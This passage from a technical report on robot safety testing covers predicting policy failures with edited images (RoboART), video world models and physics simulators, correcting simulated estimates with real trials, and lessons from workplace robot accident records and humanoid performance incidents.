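One approach needs neither a simulator nor a trial in the new condition. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe RoboART, a program from Google DeepMind that edits photographs of ordinary scenes to show a new condition and measures how unfamiliar they look to the policy. It relies on the assumption that a policy fails more often in scenes unlike those it trained on. For each condition, it works as follows:

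1. An image-editing model changes the opening camera images of ordinary runs according to a written instruction, such as "add a person". It makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network converts each edited image into a long list of numbers.
3. RoboART compares this list with the lists for ordinary training images and averages the distance to the most similar few (five for one policy, ten for the other). This average is the image's anomaly score.
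4. An image whose score exceeds a threshold counts as an anomaly.
5. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a limit by ranking past scores, without assuming a particular distribution. The team sets aside n ordinary images that the policy did not train on and ranks their scores from lowest to highest. If a new ordinary image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the k-th lowest score is at most 1 − k/(n + 1). RoboART uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × R, rounded up, and R is the policy's normal success rate. The share of ordinary images it flags then roughly matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.

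Suppose the example arm succeeds in 90% of ordinary picks and the team has set aside 99 images. Then k is 90, and the threshold is the 90th lowest score, say 0.12. The team edits 100 images to show orange evening light, and 34 of them score above 0.12, so the predicted success rate is 66%. The team then puts an orange lamp over the real table, and the arm succeeds in 12 of 20 picks, or 60%. The prediction was off by 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 20 picks is 39% to 78%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

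The conformal guarantee only limits how often RoboART flags ordinary images. It does not ensure that the policy will fail in a flagged scene, and only hardware trials can test whether it does.

### Twelve conditions on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies that pick up toys, blocks, cans and artificial fruit from a pink mat. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations in fixed light and succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. One was a standard diffusion policy, which plans short sequences of joint movements. The other was a hybrid that could also choose a point in space and have a conventional planner move the arm there.

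The twelve new conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle near the objects; a person close to the table; and a different table height. The team ran at least 20 trials per policy in each condition, more than 500 in all.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
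| Rank correlation (1 = conditions in the right order) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would reduce success far more. Someone could easily have guessed the opposite, because the demonstrations included objects all over the table but nobody standing that close. The example arm's maker promises a 10 cm range of table heights, and this result is a good reason to test the whole range.

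The trials measured only grasping, so they don't show how close the arm came to the person.

With 20 trials per condition, chance would produce an error of at most about 0.09 when averaged over many conditions. The hybrid policy's 0.10 is therefore about as good as the experiment could measure, but the standard policy's 0.19 includes real prediction mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues describe 0.19 as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials, which is fair for a single condition but not for the average.

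Accuracy also depended on how many training images RoboART compared each picture with and how many of the nearest ones it averaged. Across the settings tested, the average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for the hybrid policy and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the standard one. With one setting, the rank correlation for the standard policy fell to 0.17. The headline figures come from some of the best settings, and a team without hardware results would not know which settings to choose.

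The team also ran the detector on unedited real photographs from the new conditions. For the standard policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the images, so the team recalculated the threshold as if the policy's ordinary success rate were 80% instead of 65%. They could tell the first threshold was too strict only because they had already run the trials.

Some of the edits were crude. The team imitated a new table height by recolouring the mat and zooming in on the table. A new colour alone makes an image less familiar, so the correct prediction may be partly due to the colour. The lighting edits added a strong tint but did not move the shadows, and no condition dimmed the room. The results therefore don't show whether RoboART could predict the example arm's performance at 200 lux.

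### Retraining on the predicted weaknesses

Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, the changed table height and the blue mat. After retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in these conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often with the other colours of light and mat, for which the team had recorded no new demonstrations, and more often in ordinary conditions.

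These are useful gains from three hours of data, though large multiples are easier to achieve from a low starting point. The team did not retrain a second copy on three hours of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using RoboART to choose the conditions.

### What a photograph cannot show

RoboART can't predict the effect of anything that isn't visible in the camera image. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this, giving a change of mass as an example. If the team fills the tub with 2 kg of sand instead of 500 g, the photograph stays the same. About 10% of the images would still count as anomalies, and RoboART would still predict 90% success, although at that weight the arm drops nearly all damp tubs and a dropped tub is most likely to injure someone's foot.

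The same applies to a worn gripper pad, a weak motor or a film of oil too thin to see. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using simulation for such factors, but warn that simulated images may differ a lot from real ones.

### Running the policy in generated video

RoboART uses only the opening images of a run, so it can't show what the arm does next. A *video model* is a neural network that can show this, by generating the next frames from the current camera images and the robot's planned movements. The policy chooses its next movement based on the generated frames, the model generates the frames that follow, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person then watches the video and scores it.

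In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), including some of the RoboART team, did this with Veo 2, Google's video generator, which they trained further on robot recordings. They tested eight versions of a VLA on a two-armed robot, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box. They checked the predictions from these and later tests in more than 1,600 physical trials.

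The videos ranked the eight versions accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. A team that used such figures directly would get more false alarms than missed failures, which is the safer kind of error.

The team then edited the opening images to add a coloured cloth, small soft toys, large soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt these scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the videos correctly predicted that the soft toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but over only a few conditions.

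Videos also show how a policy fails, while RoboART returns only a percentage. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, an object from its training.

### Dangerous scenes in video

Choromanski and colleagues also generated scenes that would be dangerous to set up. Each contained a hazard that the robot could avoid only by considering both the image and the instruction. In one, a person's hand was next to a red block, and when the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

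They rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is one of the few hardware checks that concern harm instead of task success, and it would have been irresponsible to run the first test with a real hand. But they don't say how many of the predicted dangers recurred, so we can't estimate the rate of false alarms. They also don't report rebuilding any scenes that had looked safe in video, so the rate of missed failures is unknown. Video doesn't measure contact force either, so it can't show whether the gripper stayed below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand.

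Each episode lasted only eight seconds, so an attempt in which a tub slips after ten seconds would count as a success. Contact with small objects was also unreliable, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Later studies report closer agreement with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 between predicted and real success rates, with 20 physical trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies and 540 runs. In that study, the model was given each run's sequence of movements and only had to predict the outcome. This is easier than letting the policy react to generated images, where one wrong frame can lead to a wrong movement and then to worse frames.

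*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this correlation is high when the policies that do well in reality also do well in video. It can be high even when the prediction errors are large. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on the real robot, and a video model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but the prediction for the worst policy is 40 percentage points too high.

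Several studies found that video models predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 configurations of robot video models and found that many showed success when the robot's movements should have led to failure. Neither better-looking video nor a larger model reliably meant more accurate outcomes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) came closer to real success rates than a general video generator, but reports that its predictions are still too optimistic about failures that depend on contact. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), ordinary video models tend to show a failed grasp as successful. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this was measured against a physics simulator, not a real arm.

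One likely reason is that recordings of robots mostly show them succeeding. *MiraBench* suggests collecting more demonstrations of failure. Until models improve, a team should assume that a video may show the gripper holding a tub that would slip in reality.

### Video models near the failure boundary

Setting an operating limit requires knowing where a policy stops working, more than how it ranks against others. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models can show this, using a physics simulator in place of a real robot. In one set of two-armed tasks, they found 60 pairs of nearby conditions, such as two positions of an object a few centimetres apart, between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policies under both conditions in each pair in seven video models.

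The table shows how often each model correctly identified the harder condition. A tie counted as wrong.

| What changed | Simulator, run again | Best video model | Worst video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 69% | 49% |
| Orientation | 95% | 59% | 26% |
| Size | 100% | 76% | 29% |

No model was best on every factor. The model that scored 76% on size scored only 36% on orientation, so a good result on one factor did not mean a model was reliable on another.

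The models also understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). In one case, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A team that relied on any of them would have set the limit for the bottle's rotation well past the angle where the policy fails.

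The comparison was with a simulator, so the exact figures may not apply to a physical arm. But they show why agreement on average performance is weak evidence that a model predicts the limits well. An average includes many easy conditions where nearly any model predicts success, while at the limits a small error in a grasp decides the outcome.

### How many simulated failures recur

A physics simulator can include factors that a photograph doesn't show, such as mass and friction. Evidence is mixed on how well simulated failures carry over to real robot arms. Goel and colleagues' simulator predicted success rates with two altered plugs to within about 10 percentage points, but the VLAs that failed every RoboGate scene show how much results can change even between simulators.

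*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest count, from driving. The researchers simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, distance walked before stopping and length of hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven cases on a test track, with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform.

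| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 5 | 0 |

Three of the eight predicted failures were false alarms. One of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation was a missed failure, in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. The car hit the dummy in one of the runs that the simulation had predicted to be unsafe.

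Based on these figures, simulation seems to be a good way to choose what to test. Unsafe runs were rare among the simulated cases, but 5 of the 8 track runs chosen from them were unsafe. Choosing runs this way saved a lot of work, because setting up the track took about eight people half a day.

The evidence on missed failures is less encouraging. If five-eighths of the roughly 26 cases that were unsafe in simulation are also unsafe in reality, the simulator found about 16 real failures. It passed the other 1,268 cases. If only 2% of those are unsafe in reality, it missed about 25 failures, more than it found. Fifteen track runs are far too few to rule out a rate of 2%. A team should therefore run some of its physical trials on conditions chosen at random from those the simulator passed, not only on those it flagged.

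Some of the disagreement arose because an operator started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so it did not always set off at the planned moment. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the actual timings. The car's simulated path still differed from its real path by much more than repeated simulations differed from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

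### Using a simulator to choose real tests

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, turned this kind of selection into a repeated search. They pair the system they care about with a cheaper one, such as a simulator, and go back and forth between them:

1. Test the real system in a few random conditions and fit a surrogate model to the results.
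2. Pick out conditions unlike those already tested.
3. Estimate how badly the real system would do in each, by combining the surrogate's prediction with simulated results from similar conditions.
4. Test a varied selection of the worst ones on the real system, update the surrogate and repeat.

The new method was tested on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. A run failed if the robot's average deviation from the command exceeded 0.7. In two repetitions of 30 physical tests each, about 60% of the tests chosen by the new method exposed failures, compared with 50% for an existing search method. About 20% of the new method's tests produced deviations of 1.0 or more, while none of the existing method's did.

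The robot ran inside a square of cardboard boxes, and in the failed runs it came close to a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. These runs counted as failures because the robot had not kept to the commanded speed, but a safety engineer would want it to stop before hitting an obstacle. The search therefore efficiently found conditions in which a protective function worked. The simulated robot also used a different controller from the real one, so the experiment can't separate errors in the simulated physics from differences between the controllers.

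A second experiment used real driving images and a synthetic copy of the same scenes. The surrogate model recognised 18% of a vision system's failures on the real images without the synthetic results, and 49% when it used them. The other two experiments compared one simulation with another.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

Parashar and colleagues' estimate in step 3 uses a statistical technique called *control variates*, which also works without a search. The team runs n conditions both in simulation and on the robot, then runs k more in simulation only:

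corrected rate = real rate + β × (simulated rate in the extra runs − simulated rate in the paired runs)

Suppose the example arm drops the tub in 6 of 20 real picks, with conditions drawn at random from a customer's range. The simulator shows drops in 4 of those 20 conditions, 3 of them the same as in reality. In 1,000 further simulated conditions, it shows drops in 12%. The 20 paired conditions were therefore somewhat harder than usual, since their simulated drop rate was 20%, and the team should lower its estimate. The factor β depends on how closely the two sets of results agree:

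β = k / (n + k) × covariance(real, simulated) / variance(simulated)

Here β is about 0.55, and the corrected drop rate is 30% + 0.55 × (12% − 20%), or about 26%.

The correction also reduces the variance of the estimate, multiplying it by 1 − ρ² × k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The table shows how many real trials alone would give the same precision as 20 real trials plus 1,000 simulated ones.

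| Correlation between simulation and reality | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 97 |

Parashar and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.15 in one of their driving experiments and about 0.5 in the other. At those correlations, a thousand simulated runs are worth between zero and six extra real runs. A simulator can replace many real trials only if it closely matches the robot in each condition.

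The method corrects an average but doesn't locate a boundary. It also can't make up for failures the simulator never produces. If the simulated arm never traps a hand, the simulated results don't vary, so there is nothing to compare with reality and the estimate depends entirely on the real trials. The paired conditions must also be a fair sample. Parashar and colleagues choose theirs by search and use the surrogate's predictions in place of real results, which they acknowledge can bias the estimate.

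### Appearance, geometry, contact and weight

The methods differ in which factors they can predict, so a team may need more than one of them.

| Method | Appearance | Geometry | Contact | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | Good at ranking coloured light, backgrounds and added objects | Right about one change in table height | No prediction | No prediction |
| Video models | Good at ranking backgrounds and added objects | Poor near the failure boundary | Often too optimistic | No information unless it shows in the image |
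| Physics simulators | Depends on how realistic the images are | Close to reality for two altered plugs | Depends on the friction model | Included in the calculation, but not checked in these studies |

The appearance column has the strongest support, because both Google DeepMind teams compared their predictions with hundreds of real trials. Even there, the evidence supports the predicted order of the conditions more than the exact success rates.

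The evidence is weakest for weight, because RoboART, the Veo tests, the track tests and the four-legged robot tests did not vary the weight of objects. A video model starts from an image in which a 500 g tub and a 2 kg tub look identical, so it cannot predict which one the gripper will drop. A simulator calculates weight exactly from the mass it is given, but whether the tub slips also depends on friction, which is hard to simulate. By the grip formula, a friction coefficient that is 20% too high makes the predicted weight limit 20% too high. For damp tubs that actually start to slip at 1.5 kg, the simulator would put the limit at about 1.8 kg and miss the failures in between.

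The team can reduce this error before it simulates anything. It covers a board with the same rubber as the gripper's fingers, puts a damp tub on it and tilts the board until the tub slides. The tangent of that angle is the friction coefficient, so a tub that starts to slide at about 12° has a coefficient of 0.22. Repeating this with several tubs, some wetter than others, gives the range of values to simulate. The team can then check the predicted limit with a few dozen real picks around it.

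## What accidents and test engineers show about missed conditions

A simulator or an edited photograph can only predict failures in conditions that somebody thought to include, but robots in use also meet other conditions. Accident records reveal some of these, and studies of test engineers help explain why nobody tested for them beforehand.

### Who gets hurt

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) reviews the severe-injury reports that US employers file with OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, and identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and resulted in 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and resulted in 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

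Larry Layne, of the US research institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that 83% of these cases involved stationary robots and that in 78% a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. *Robots make workplaces safer but bring risks*, an article from the industrial tool supplier MSC Direct, cites a study of 369 accidents to robot operators in South Korea. In over half, the robot trapped the worker under or between its parts, and a third were collisions. The article links most cases to "irresponsible approaches" by workers, but testers should treat a careless approach as another condition to test.

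Most tests of robot arms assume that people stay away or approach from outside, but a maintenance worker is already inside the fence, perhaps with their head beside the arm. OSHA's *Robotics* cites a case published by NIOSH in 1984, in which a robot pinned a maintenance worker between its back end and a steel safety pole. A boundary test could have revealed this hazard. The tester moves the arm slowly through its full range and measures the gap to every fixed object, including those behind it, where only a technician would stand. *Robotics* describes the accident in one sentence and doesn't explain why the robot could move with somebody inside its range. A better interlock might have mattered more than moving the pole.

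An MSC Direct article mentions a similar case from 2022, in which a spot-welding robot crushed an employee who was working on it. The article gives this as an example of an improperly locked robot starting up during maintenance. A tester can check for this by leaving off each lock in turn and trying to start the robot with nobody inside the fence.

### What the records leave out

Employers have to tell OSHA about an injury only if it leads to an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye. Electrical Contractor's *OSHA releases seven year lookback on workplace accidents* counts 70,206 reports from 2015 to 2021 and notes that OSHA calls the reporting incomplete. Of the roughly 10,000 reports a year, about ten involve robots. If the example arm drops a tub that breaks a worker's toe, and the worker goes home the same day, the accident is not in these reports. If the tub lands beside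 the worker's foot, usually nobody records the drop at all.

Compensation claims include milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 58% of claims resulted from contact with objects and equipment, and 21% from overexertion and similar strain, which no collision test would reveal. About three-quarters of the claims involved arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. People spend far more time within reach of these arms than of fenced ones, so their larger share of claims doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

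Comparing the two requires knowing how many hours each kind of robot ran with people nearby. OSHA calculates its injury rates per 100,000 full-time workers, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* counts robots, not hours. Ten severe accidents a year would be one per 100 million hours if robots ran near people for a billion hours that year, but one per 10 million if they ran for 100 million. Accident records can therefore show that a condition is dangerous, but not how often a robot in that condition will hurt somebody.

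### Humanoids in front of an audience

Makers of humanoid robots say they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by the machines, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. But several performances in 2026 went wrong. Accounts of these incidents come from companies, witnesses and the press, so the causes are less certain than they would be after an official investigation.

In early 2026, a dancing humanoid hit a table at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, and scattered plates and food until staff dragged it away. Haidilao said the robot had not malfunctioned but was performing preprogrammed movements closer to the table than usual, at a guest's request (HotNews.ro, *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*). An employee said instead that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance, according to a Mercury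 News report cited in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026).

Both explanations could be true. The robot's arms might clear a nearby table in the gentle dance and a distant one in the vigorous dance, but hit a nearby table in the vigorous dance. This would be a corner case, and a simple test could have found it by running every dance beside an empty table and moving the table 10 cm closer each time. The press accounts give neither the distance nor the dance that was running when the robot hit the table, so we can't tell from them which factor mattered.

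The staff also struggled to stop the robot. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes an employee holding on to it while apparently looking for the controls in a phone app. Joanna Stern, an analyst for NBC News, said the robot should have an emergency stop, but that the staff didn't seem to know how to use it. A realistic test would time how long a waiter takes to stop the robot when asked without warning, because an engineer in a laboratory already knows where the stop button is. Nobody was hurt in Cupertino, but diners at a hot-pot restaurant sit around boiling broth, which a malfunctioning robot could spill on them.

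During a show in Xinjiang, China, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a young boy in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), he was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react.

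A kick with no sensor check will hit whatever is in the way, so a test with a child-sized dummy would probably have confirmed only that. Testing the safeguard, which seems to have been the staff, would have been more useful. If an attendant needs two seconds to notice a child and stop the robot, a child moving at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so the audience would have to stay more than 3 m beyond the reach of the kick. Cutting the power to a robot standing on one leg could also bring it down on the child.

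The force of the kick is uncertain. Lim puts it at about 100 N for the G1 and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 N is only what such an object weighs at rest. Under the collision formula in the 2016 specification, a 2 kg foot and shin moving at about 0.5 m/s would hit an 18 kg child with 100 N if the child's body were as stiff as an adult's chest. If the child's abdomen were only a tenth as stiff, the same force would require a speed of 1.5 m/s. A spinning kick is probably faster than either speed, so the true force may have been several times higher than 100 N. Engineers could measure it by having the robot kick a force sensor a few times.

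NDTV also describes a robot that tripped seconds into a performance at a school sports day in Xinjiang and kept throwing kung-fu kicks after it fell. NDTV says the number of people confused it, but uneven ground or a bump could also have made it fall. Whatever the cause, the routine apparently kept running. Engineers can test for this by pushing the robot over onto a mat halfway through each routine and checking that the kicks stop. The test takes minutes and doesn't require them to guess where the audience will stand.

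### How engineers choose what to test

For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions, then excluded two whose work did not involve robots. Three of the remaining ten worked from a list of system requirements, and one of them said the team judges its tests by how many requirements they cover. At another company, developers write a test plan for each new or changed feature. Neither approach would lead a tester to a condition that no requirement mentions, such as a guest who asks for the robot to come closer.

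The interviewees relied on field tests to expose their robots to such conditions. Two teams spent one or two weeks in the field after each development cycle, and another went out once or twice a week. All the interviewees knew the advantages of simulation, but few used it for testing. The chief technology officer of a start-up said it was the best way to test some of the company's software, but that the company didn't use it for this.

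Some interviewees did test at the limits. One of the 12 practices the researchers listed is robustness testing, in which engineers create an extreme condition, such as a faulty sensor, to find out where safe operation ends. The study doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers set out to record the range of practices, not how often each was used.

Afzal's team ran a survey in November 2019, advertising it on robotics forums, social media and mailing lists, and 82 people completed it. Of these, 28 had decided against simulation on at least one project. They could give several reasons, and 15 said they lacked the time or resources, while 15 said simulation wasn't realistic enough. One participant's simulator didn't model the tyres, so it was wrong at high speed, in corners and under hard braking. A simulator like that can be accurate in ordinary driving and still mislead a team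 looking for the limits.

Of the 69 participants who had tested in simulation, 27 had never tried to automate those tests, and 33 of the 42 who had tried ran into difficulties. Some simulators needed a person at the screen. One team had to connect a monitor to its server before the program would run properly, and another used a tool that clicked the buttons automatically. Other participants complained of crashes, fragile interfaces and the cost of renting graphics processors. A team that has to start every run by hand will probably test the nominal conditions and a few others, and skip the thousands of runs that a failure search needs.

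These answers are partly out of date. Many of the people who took part in 2019 could not have done RoboGate's 30,000 runs in less than 14 hours on one workstation. Everyone who completed the survey had used a simulator, probably because a survey about simulators attracts people who use them. Its figure of 85% who test in simulation is therefore likely to be too high for robot developers in general, and the ten interviewees are too few to give a better figure.

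Even so, researchers have concentrated on simulation. Of the papers Chur and colleagues reviewed, 43 were mainly about testing in simulation and 13 about testing in the real world. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022) found that surprisingly little was known about how people test service robots, such as robot waiters.

### Automated tests at one company

Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, studied one company that did automate its testing. ANYbotics, in Zurich, makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. The researchers adapted Surrealist, a tool that searches for failures in drones. Surrealist starts from a scene that a person has designed, such as two boxes 2 m apart, then moves, resizes and turns the obstacles to make the robot pass as close to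 them as possible.

They first ran the search against an experimental navigation program, A. They then tested another program, B, on the resulting scenes, and finally ran a new search against B.

| Program tested | Search aimed at | Success | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

In a safety stop, a separate protective function halts the robot because it is about to hit something. The task fails, but nobody gets hurt. B had fewer safety stops in the scenes aimed at A than in those aimed at B. The difference is small, but it is a reason to run a new search for each version as well as repeat the old tests.

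ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its own software. The results are confidential, so the published evidence is a survey of eight engineers, only three of whom had used the tool. All eight rated it effective at finding unknown failures. However, the researchers include the tool's developers and ANYbotics employees, who have an interest in a good result.

One engineer said Surrealist had already shown every failure they had seen. Yet during the same six months, field tests of the current release found two new types of failure. The engineer may have been thinking of a later period or of different failures, but the contradiction is a reason for researchers to check what engineers say against test logs.

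### Turning a field failure into a test

ANYbotics had the two new failures turned into simulated tests. A developer of Surrealist built starting scenes that targeted the failures, and the tool generated variations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the engineers rated this approach 4.4 for checking that a repair works and 3.3 for finding the cause. About a third rated the effort of rebuilding a field failure as high. One suggestion was to generate the scenes automatically from the robot's depth data.

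Suppose the example arm drops a damp 600 g tub at a customer's site, although the maker released it for tubs of up to 650 g. The team could proceed like this:

1. Save the logs, camera images, software version, gripper pads and the tub itself before anybody cleans up.
2. Feed the recorded images to the same policy. If it chooses a good grasp, the cause is probably physical. This can't show whether a new policy would have held the tub, because the recorded images don't change when the arm moves differently.
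3. Repeat the pick over a foam mat, and return one condition at a time to normal. Here the drops stop when somebody rinses the tub, which had washing-up liquid on it.
4. Measure the friction on a tilting board. If the coefficient is 0.08, the grip formula gives a limit of about 540 g, so a 600 g tub should slip.
5. Add soap residue to the list of factors, and test several amounts of it with several masses.
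6. Repair the problem, for example with a rinse before each pick, and repeat a few of the soapy picks after every software update.

Step 5 is easy to skip, but a team that saves only the original tub as a test may end up with an arm that handles that tub and drops the next soapy one. If the drop doesn't recur in step 3, the team can't dismiss it as a fluke, because 20 successful picks are too few to rule out a real problem.

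The maker then has to tell its other customers. Lim mentions that a G1 injured a child with a swinging arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi in March 2026. If that report is right, the danger to a child within reach of a performing G1 was known roughly three months before the kick in Xinjiang.

A team can also learn from near misses if the robot records them. ANYbotics counts safety stops separately from other failures, so it can see where the robot nearly hit something. The example arm could log every tub that slides a few millimetres in its fingers without falling. If ten tubs slide for every one that falls, the team will usually notice the soap well before a falling tub hurts someone.
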